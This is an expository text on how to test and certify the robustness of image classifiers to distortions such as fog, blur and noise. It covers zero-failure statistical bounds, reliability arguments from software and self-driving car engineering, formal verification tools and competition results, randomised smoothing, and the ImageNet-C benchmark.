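Human vision gives some reason for optimism, because Hu and colleagues found that people keep their accuracy under considerable frost, blur and noise. Images distorted up to that level must still contain enough information for some classifier to label them as well as people do, so their Bayes error is no higher than the human error rate. This does not show that current training methods can find such a classifier, and it does not apply to distortions that make people fail too.

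If a model is meant to operate in daylight with at least 150 metres of visibility, a defensible promise might therefore be that it correctly classifies at least 99.9% of photographs taken in those conditions when σ is at most 0.1 and people agree on the label.

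## How much testing is needed to show that failures are rare

A model that classifies at least 99.9% of photographs correctly fails on at most 1 in 1,000. Testing can support a claim of this failure rate if the test photographs are a fair sample of those the model will be used on. The number of photographs needed depends on how rare the failures have to be.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the highest failure rate that a buyer will accept, and let a tester draw n pictures independently from the conditions of use. If the model's true failure rate is p, it gets any one picture right with probability 1 − p and all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. A worse model is even less likely to get them all right. The tester therefore chooses n so that this probability is at most 5%:

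(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

A model that passes meets the requirement "at 95% confidence", meaning that a model with a failure rate above p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. Passing does not mean that the model is 95% likely to meet the requirement, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

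Good models can also fail this test. A model that fails on 1 picture in 100,000, ten times better than a requirement of 1 in 10,000, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 tests. A tester can allow for one failure by planning about 47,400 tests, but has to decide this before starting. Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. If a developer tests 20 versions on fresh pictures and each has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes.

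Tests can easily fail to be independent. A camera that runs at 30 frames per second records 29,956 frames in under 17 minutes, probably in one kind of weather and with the same dirt on the lens. If the frames within each minute all succeed or fail together, the recording amounts to 17 independent tests, which support a bound of only 16%. A similar problem arises with 100 distorted versions of each of 300 photographs. If the model fails on certain photographs under every distortion, as with the black dogs in the earlier example, the 30,000 images amount to only 300 tests of that weakness, and the bound is 1%.

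### Too many combinations to try

The benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich has 15 main corruptions, including fog, blur and Gaussian noise, at five severities each. Each corruption can be absent or have one of the five severities, which makes six settings, so a single photograph has

6^15 = 470,184,984,576

versions. A computer that classifies 1,000 images per second would need almost 15 years to get through them. The count also ignores the order of the corruptions and the random pattern of the noise, both of which change the picture.

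Testing small combinations of corruptions is feasible. Each photograph has 2,625 versions with exactly two corruptions and 56,875 with exactly three, and the same computer can test all of them in about a minute. These tests would reveal a failure that fog and blur cause together, but not one that appears only when four corruptions are combined.

Random sampling also avoids the problem, because the zero-failure bound does not depend on how many combinations exist. If all 470 billion are equally likely, 29,956 random draws without a failure support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, although the tester has seen only one combination in 16 million. That bound still allows up to 47 million combinations to fail, and the test does not show which ones.

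However, it is a poor assumption that all combinations are equally likely, because a version drawn this way has 12.5 of the 15 corruptions on average, and many such pictures would no longer show a recognisable dog. A useful test needs a realistic distribution P over the combinations, and the less realistic P is, the less informative the bound.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of life-critical systems faced this problem long before neural networks were common. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure, and a single failure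 gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

They convert a failure rate per input into one per mission with the formula

1 − (1 − p)^(K·t)

where K is the number of inputs per hour and t is the length of the mission in hours. The conversion matters for cameras. A model that fails on 1 picture in 10,000 and receives ten pictures a second has a 97% chance of at least one error every hour, if errors are independent. To meet the one-in-a-billion requirement for ten hours, it could fail on no more than about 3 pictures in 10^15. A single wrong picture may do no harm if the next frames correct it, so the requirement for the whole car need not apply to each picture.

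Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

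The second is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote, and each fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per run. If they fail independently, at least two fail on the same run with a probability of about 3p², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, the system then has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that chance could be as high as 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Independence is no safer to assume for neural networks when the same fog distorts all their inputs at once.

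Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering more kinds of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They accepted that combining these sources raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not by enough to solve the problem.

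These conclusions apply to extremely low failure rates. A phone app that may mislabel 1 photograph in 1,000 needs only 2,995 tests. Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but are quick to test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for their example falls to 1.3 years. A medical scanner might be closer to this case than a car's camera, although someone would still have to check whether each answer was right.

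### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar statistics to autonomous vehicles for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If p is set to that rate, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death. Their imagined test fleet of 100 cars, driving 24 hours a day at an average of 25 miles per hour, would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

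| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| No more deaths per mile than human drivers, with none during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, with an observed rate 20% lower | 5 billion | about 230 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | about 400 years |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale. Their calculation assumes that the risk per mile is constant and that each mile is independent of the others. In practice, developers update the software during testing, which can change the risk, and a storm affects many consecutive miles.

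The estimate of 400 years assumes a fleet of 100 cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should be so small. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair, but a fleet that large would probably consist of cars already in public use, so the public would be exposed to the risk before the evidence was available.

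Distorted inputs make the requirement harder to meet. If fog covers 1% of the miles, a manufacturer that wants to claim the same rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in fog needs 275 million foggy miles, or 27.5 billion miles in total on ordinary routes.

### Counting evidence from before the test

The mileage calculation leaves out everything the manufacturer knew before the first drive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include that knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on this distribution, and nobody can justify all of its details. Zhao and colleagues require the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the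 failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate any car could achieve. The method then uses the prior distribution that fits these statements and gives the least favourable result.

For a test without failures, this worst case puts probability θ at the goal ε and the rest just above the limit p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

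θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

In the main example, p is the human death rate and ε is a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the car's death rate has reached ε, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, it rises to 476 million. The required distance stays the same when prior confidence is close to 50%.

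The saving depends on the prior confidence being justified. An assessor who starts at 90% needs the test only to reach 95%, and one who starts at 95% needs no test miles. But the prior confidence is that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which would take about 27.5 billion miles to prove by driving alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is plausible for a simple mechanism with clear inputs. If the subsystem relies on a neural network to recognise that fog or dirt has made the camera unreliable, engineers first need evidence that the network does this reliably.

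The method can also be much stricter than the classical calculation. In a scenario with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles with the 90% prior, compared with 5 billion for the classical method. A test without deaths, however long, can't support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that level.

Earlier test miles may no longer apply when a car moves to another city or gets new software. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles in the first city. If an assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs another 170 million. Modest doubt about whether the new city has similar weather can therefore remove the benefit of the earlier miles.

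Zhao and colleagues warn against measuring safety by disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Developers might prefer to count these because they are far more common than deaths, but drivers sometimes intervene needlessly, and as the car improves they may pay less attention and miss real dangers. A falling disengagement rate is also weak evidence about the latest version, since one update can raise the failure rate.

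### Sampling the distortions of one input

Random sampling can also estimate probabilistic robustness for a single input. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) model the likely disturbances of the input, draw many samples from that model and count how often the classifier's answer changes. They compare each answer with the original one, so the result measures stability, not accuracy.

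Their main argument is that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is a poor substitute for this probability. In one of their examples, there are two input values and the decision boundary forms a right angle. If an input lies inside the corner, one standard deviation of the noise from each side, random noise changes the answer 29% of the time. If the boundary is a single straight line at the same distance, the figure is 16%. The nearest error is equally far away in both cases, but in the corner the noise can cause an error by crossing either side.

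Scher and Trügler tested the method on a small neural network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 kilometres. Its inputs are ten weather variables from a data set on a 25 by 25 kilometre grid. The data set includes ten alternative estimates for each time, so they could work out how uncertain the variables were and how their errors were correlated. Many predictions almost never changed under this uncertainty, and none changed more than half the time. The distance to the nearest adversarial example could not have shown this. However, the uncertainty estimates were unusually good, and few camera makers have comparable estimates for the effects of fog or mud.

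With N independent samples and a failure rate p, the typical error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), whether the input has ten values or 150,528. For a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 samples give an error of about 0.1 percentage points. Scher and Trügler's claim that sampling is bound to fail for inputs with many dimensions is therefore too pessimistic for estimating a probability, though high dimensions do make it harder to describe realistic distortions and to find every region where the model fails. For some models sampling may be unnecessary, because the decision boundaries are explicit and software can integrate the probability on each side. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) applies the same measure to decision trees and related models, which have such boundaries.

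### Finding rare failures faster

Estimating a small failure rate p by plain sampling, with a typical relative error of 10%, takes about 100/p samples, which is 100 billion if p is one in a billion. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of samples needed with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a sequence of more common ones.

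The method needs a score that rises as the model approaches an error. For a classifier, this is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label, so an error occurs when the difference reaches zero. A typical run works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 distorted versions of the input and compute the score of each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest scores, and use the lowest score among them as the new threshold.
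3. Copy these survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
4. Repeat from the second step until the threshold reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If, after six rounds, 30% of the next set are errors, the estimate is 0.1^6 × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. With 1,000 random steps per copy, a round takes 10 million runs of the model. Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion therefore takes roughly 90 million runs, instead of 100 billion with plain sampling. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, plain sampling needs fewer runs.

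Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of 500 stated properties could fail and the other 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no failures for 8 of the 172. The splitting method found failures for all of them, typically in about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On small photographs, including a test with a network of about 2 million parameters, its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

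An estimate of zero from this method means only that the probability is below a threshold the user chose. The random steps must explore the distortions thoroughly, or the estimate will be biased. A small pocket of errors is especially easy to miss if nearby scores don't indicate it. The photograph experiments used uniform changes to each pixel, which are much simpler than fog or mud. The method also needs slight variations of a near-failure on demand. Software can generate these with synthetic fog, but a test driver can't reproduce real fog and make it slightly thicker, so splitting does not shorten a road test.

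### When fog is more common than expected

All of these calculations assume that the test distortions come from the distribution the model will meet in use. If 1% of the 29,956 test pictures, about 300, show fog and the model gets every picture right, the bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. That bound may not hold if the manufacturer then sells the product in a place where 10% of pictures show fog.

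For fog alone, 300 tests without a failure can only support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If fog makes up 10% of the pictures in use, failures in fog could affect up to 10% × 1% = 0.1% of all pictures. The overall bound then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In general, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a condition's share of pictures in use to its share in the test.

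| Share of pictures with fog in use (1% in the test) | Bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

These are upper limits, and a model that handles fog well will do better. But a model that fails on 1 foggy picture in 200, and on no other pictures, can still fail too often in the foggier place. Its failure rate is 1 in 20,000 with the test's mixture of weather, which is half the permitted rate, and 1 in 2,000 in the foggier place, which is five times the permitted rate.

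The manufacturer can restore the original bound with 29,956 new pictures in the right proportions, or with about 300,000 in the old proportions. If it does not know how common fog will be, it can run 29,956 tests in fog and another 29,956 in clear weather. If neither set contains a failure, the bound of 1 in 10,000 holds for any mixture of the two. The same approach would work for thick and thin fog or for clean and dirty lenses, but each added condition requires more tests, and testing 470 billion combinations this way is not feasible.

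A model could make no errors on a test without foggy pictures and still misclassify every foggy picture. In a place where 10% of pictures are foggy, its overall failure rate would then be at least 10%.

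## What can be proved for a bounded set of distortions

However many distorted pictures a tester tries, the model may still fail on one that the tester did not draw. A certificate rules this out within a stated region. The developer chooses an input x and a set R of distorted versions of it, for example every image in which each of the 150,528 values differs from the photograph by at most one brightness level, and then proves that

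f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in R

If f(x) is the true label and every image in R still has that label, the model has worst-case robustness over R. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods of this kind.

One line of arithmetic was enough for the simple model that outputs "bright". Neural networks are harder because they alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear step. The most common such step is ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

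### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity in the network can take. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose the model outputs "dog" if y is below 0.35 and "wolf" otherwise. The clean input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and a distortion can move each by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. The calculation has four steps:

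1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ also lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
4. The output y therefore lies between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

These bounds do not prove that the answer stays "dog", because 0.4 is above 0.35. The answer does stay "dog", however, because both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval bounds are wider because they are calculated as if x₁ could take different values in the two terms. To reach 0.4, x₁ would have to be 1.1 in one term and 0.9 in the other.

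Anything proved with interval bounds is true, but the bounds can be too wide to prove some true properties, and the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer. Many tools therefore use linear bound propagation, which bounds each quantity by a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. In the example, x₁ cancels out and the bounds are exactly ±0.2. This method approximates only when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. For instance, if a lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) is never above the line (a + 1)/2, which is exact at both ends but 0.5 too high at a = 0.

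### Exact methods and their cost

Given enough time, an exact method either proves the property or finds a counterexample. One such method is branch and bound, which divides the problem whenever the bounds are too loose. The interval calculation gives ±0.3 for y both when x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.0] and when it lies in [1.0, 1.1]. Since 0.3 is below 0.35, this proves that the answer is "dog" in the whole region. In networks with thousands of inputs, tools more often split on whether the input to a ReLU is negative or positive.

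Mixed-integer programming passes all these cases to a general optimiser. For a ReLU with output h and an input a between l < 0 and u > 0, it adds a switch z that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·z, h ≤ a − l·(1 − z)

Setting z to 1 forces h = a, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The optimiser maximises y, and the property holds if the maximum is below 0.35.

Satisfiability solvers search directly for a violation, here an input in the region that gives y ≥ 0.35. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. The algorithm temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input and repairs the mismatch later. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repeated repairs. In the paper's experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve all the others.

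In the worst case there is no such shortcut. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false. The condition "A or B or not C" then becomes

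1 − ReLU(C − A − B)

which is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 in every other case. A network can add up k such conditions, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes the total k. Further ReLUs can exclude fractional inputs. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does.

Verification tools can still solve many individual problems. The annual VNN-COMP contest runs these tools on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 logic puzzles written as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them.

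### What size of network and region is feasible

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which recommend whether to turn and how sharply. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving this property took 110 hours in total for 41 of the networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Better algorithms and graphics processors contributed to this improvement.

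The competition also included much larger networks. The table shows the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
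| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

VGG-16 takes photographs of the same size as the running example, so verification at that scale is possible. But the test included only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The much smaller transformers were harder to verify, partly because they contain more kinds of nonlinear step and partly because the designers had removed the easy cases. The shares in the table therefore do not estimate how often verification would succeed on ordinary photographs.

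No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although the best of them classifies 96% of clean German signs correctly. Each problem let every pixel value change by up to a limit of between 1 and 15 brightness levels. The counterexamples are worst cases within these limits and do not show how often ordinary sensor noise causes an error.

A better guide to the state of the art is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that the answer stays the same. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, one network classifies 83.5% of clean images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each pixel value may change by up to 2 levels. For changes of up to 8 levels, a separately trained network has 57.2% clean accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. Moderate fog changes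 pixel values by far more than 8 levels. A wider network for the 2-level case has only 60.3% certified accuracy, but the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on another 14.3% of the images, some of which may be robust.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner was penalized once for this, and a new tool, Agate, was penalized 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had no penalties in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. ACT's results on the transformer problems need an independent check. It reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than the winner, but made ten errors on other problems. The set's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed.

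Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers work with a limited number of digits. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee protection against rounding errors. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof, which a separate, simpler program could then check.

### Randomised smoothing

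Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It turns a model f into a new model g, whose answer is the one that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise is added to the input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if f outputs "dog" for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g outputs "dog" for every image within a distance of

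r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof uses the same flat-edge geometry as the earlier bound on the distance from noisy images to errors. Suppose the noise is centred on a different image, at distance r from the original. The share of "dog" answers falls fastest if all the other answers lie beyond a flat edge at right angles to the move. It then becomes

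Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). No arrangement of errors can do worse, so the result holds for any model f, however large.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If f outputs "dog" for all 299 of 299 noisy copies, the zero-failure bound shows with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99, so the radius of 1.16 also holds with 95% confidence. The radius grows slowly with more samples. If all of 100,000 copies give "dog", the radius at 99.9% confidence is still only 1.9.

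A radius of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. Brightening the whole picture by one level moves it a distance of 1.52, because all 150,528 values change, and turning one white pixel black moves it 1.73. The certificate covers neither change. It also applies to g, not f, so the product has to run the network hundreds or thousands of times per photograph. And f has to recognise dogs through noise with a standard deviation of 128 brightness levels, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean pictures.

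### Describing a distortion by a few parameters

Fog, brightness changes and camera movement alter nearly every pixel, but in a coordinated way. A developer who describes the distortion by its parameters can exclude images that the distortion could never produce. In the tiny network, suppose a brightness change b, between −0.1 and 0.1, shifts both inputs equally, so that x₁ = 1 + b and x₂ = b. Then x₁ − x₂ is always 1, and x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 2b lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic now gives the exact range of y, −0.2 to 0.2, and proves the property that it could not prove before.

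Smoothing benefits in the same way. Suppose a developer adds random brightness shifts with a standard deviation of 20 levels, instead of separate noise for each pixel, and f labels 99% of the results "dog". The formula then certifies g for any uniform shift of up to 46 levels, provided no pixel reaches the limits of the brightness range. With separate noise for each pixel, the certificate did not cover even a one-level shift.

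Fog takes more work because its effect depends on distance. In the standard fog formula, each pixel moves steadily from its clean value towards the brightness of the fog as the thickness β rises, so its lowest and highest values over any range of β are at the ends of that range. For example, a pixel with brightness 100 that shows something 50 metres away, in fog of brightness 200, rises to 163 between clear air and a visibility of 150 metres (β = 0.02). If every pixel could vary that much independently, no proof would succeed. But if the developer divides the range of β into 100 equal steps, this pixel moves by at most one level within each step. A hundred proofs over these small regions then cover every thickness of fog in the range, while tests at 100 values of β would cover only those values.

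Pixels showing more distant parts of the scene change faster and need finer steps. The number of proofs also multiplies with each added parameter, so with 100 steps each for fog thickness, fog brightness and blur strength, a single photograph needs a million proofs. Proofs for rotation and camera movement work similarly, except that software has to bound each pixel's value as edges in the scene pass across it.

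In one set of vision problems in the 2026 competition, tools had to prove that a network would keep the same label, out of 20, when the camera moved or turned slightly, or find a counterexample. The images were 32 by 56 pixels and came from detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms. The winning tool proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples for 6. The movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres in either direction or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one centimetre of camera travel in such steps would take 500 proofs for each scene.

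The camera problems also allow each pixel to vary independently between its lowest and highest value during the movement, so the region includes images that no camera position would produce. A proof over this larger region is still valid for the real movement, but a counterexample may be one of these extra images.

If no simple formula describes a distortion, a second neural network can generate the distorted images. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 72 problems in which a generator slants handwritten digits and a classifier has to recognise the result. Six tools solved all of them, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8. The proofs cover the slants that the generator produces, so they apply to real handwriting only as far as the generator imitates it well.

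### Lidar readings and aircraft positions

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues examined a network that parks a simulated car. Its inputs include 61 lidar distances from each of the last five frames. For each of three situations with a risk of collision, they defined two dangerous outputs, such as strong acceleration to the left when a car is parked on that side. Without noise, the verification tool Marabou found none of the six dangerous outputs. They also tested the network with Gaussian noise on the lidar readings, using 1,000 runs for each noise level. In one setting, the strong acceleration to the left occurred in 11% of cases.

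In most of the tests, as the noise increased, the network's dangerous outputs first became more common and then less common, because the car more often stayed where it was. Testing only at the highest severity would therefore have missed the worst results.

The 11% figure is a statistical estimate, not a certificate. Bellotti and colleagues appear to have checked one sampled set of readings at a time, and for fixed readings a verifier gives the same answer as running the network once. A certificate would prove that no combination of the 305 lidar values, each varying within stated limits, leads to the dangerous output. The researchers mention verification over ranges of inputs as future work.

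Noise in position readings raises a further difficulty, because one wrong instruction to an aircraft may do no harm while a series of them causes a collision. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, therefore studied whole flights with ACAS Xu. They worked backwards from a collision:

1. List the earlier states and turns that could have led to the current state.
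2. For each one, run a verifier repeatedly to find the smallest error in the readings that would make the network choose that turn.
3. Extend the flight that has needed the least noise so far, measured by its largest error at any step.
4. Stop when a flight reaches back to a safe starting point.

The search always extends the flight with the least noise, so no smaller error can lead from a safe start to a collision it finds, up to a tolerance of 0.01% of each reading's range. The smallest error it found for any collision was 0.63% of the range, or about 2 degrees for an angle. When only the direction to the other aircraft had errors, the smallest was 1.38%, or about 5 degrees.

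The proof covers only the sampled collision states, so another might need less than 0.63%. The figure is also a worst case. Most of the flights needed errors in more than three quarters of their steps, each pushing the network towards a particular turn. Independent random errors would rarely produce this pattern, though a sensor with a persistent bias might come closer.

Krish and colleagues also compared their method with three earlier attack methods on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Their method found that 1.6% noise was enough to make the system fail from the chosen starting points. The best of the earlier attacks first succeeded at 1.65%, but the other two needed 13.2% and 14.7%. A developer who relied on either of the weaker attacks would have overestimated the system's tolerance at least eightfold.

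### Other inputs, other distortions and wrong specifications

A certificate applies to only one photograph. Certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images is a statistical result that may not hold for pictures from another camera or city. A product could instead try to certify each picture as it arrives. Interval bounds are fast enough because they take only about twice as much computation as running the network, but an exact search that lasts minutes is too slow for a moving car. Nobody knows the true label in use, so a certificate would show that the product's answer is stable but not that it is correct.

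The proof also covers only the distortions in its formula. A certificate for fog with a visibility of at least 150 metres does not cover mud on the lens, or headlights that make the fog brighter in one part of the picture. Including sensor noise as well as fog requires a wider region, and Gaussian noise has no maximum. If the developer allows each value to move by up to four standard deviations, about ten of the 150,528 values in a typical photograph will exceed that limit. With a limit of six standard deviations, about 3 photographs in 10,000 will contain such a value. Even if the standard deviation is one brightness level, the six-standard-deviation limit means the proof must allow every value to move by 6 levels in either direction, which is already difficult for networks that classify much smaller pictures.

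Finally, the specification may be wrong. The region may include images that violate the label-preservation condition, such as one in which mud hides the dog. In their tests of ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Their tool found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. The counterexamples exposed this mistake, but if a network satisfies a faulty requirement, the verifier reports a successful proof with no sign of the error.

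## Benchmarks that add synthetic noise, blur, weather and compression

Current proofs of robustness cover only small changes to one photograph at a time. Researchers usually measure a model's robustness to heavy blur, fog or compression by distorting labelled photographs with software and counting the model's errors. They test every model on the same distorted photographs, and the results estimate average-case robustness.

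Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, ran an early large test of this kind. They applied blur, Gaussian noise, lower contrast and two kinds of compression to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 1,000 categories. Four standard networks of the time lost accuracy quickly under blur and noise. With noise of 90 brightness levels, their average accuracy was below 20%, although Dodge and Karam judged the objects still easy for a person to recognise. JPEG compression did little harm until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. In one of the networks, blur changed the output of the first layer only slightly but changed the output of the last convolutional layer considerably.

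### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, partly to keep researchers from picking distortions that suit their own methods. The benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which developers keep out of training.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise (stray pixels with extreme values) |
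| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C applies each of its 15 corruptions at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million pictures in total. Apart from the light JPEG compression used to save the files, each version has only one corruption, so the benchmark covers 75 of the 470 billion combinations counted earlier.

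Some of the corruptions are rough imitations. The software draws fog as a random cloud pattern, different for each photograph, and ignores distance, so a dog in the foreground can lose as much contrast as the hills behind it. In the standard fog formula, distant objects lose more contrast than near ones. The severity levels also have no physical units, so an engineer whose system is designed for visibility down to 150 metres cannot look up which fog severity matches that limit.

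ImageNet-C is meant to test whether a model can handle distortions it was not trained on, as people can when they recognise objects through an unfamiliar photo filter. The 2018 version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich), therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages it and asks researchers to state whether they did. Both versions include four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter, for tuning models before the final test.

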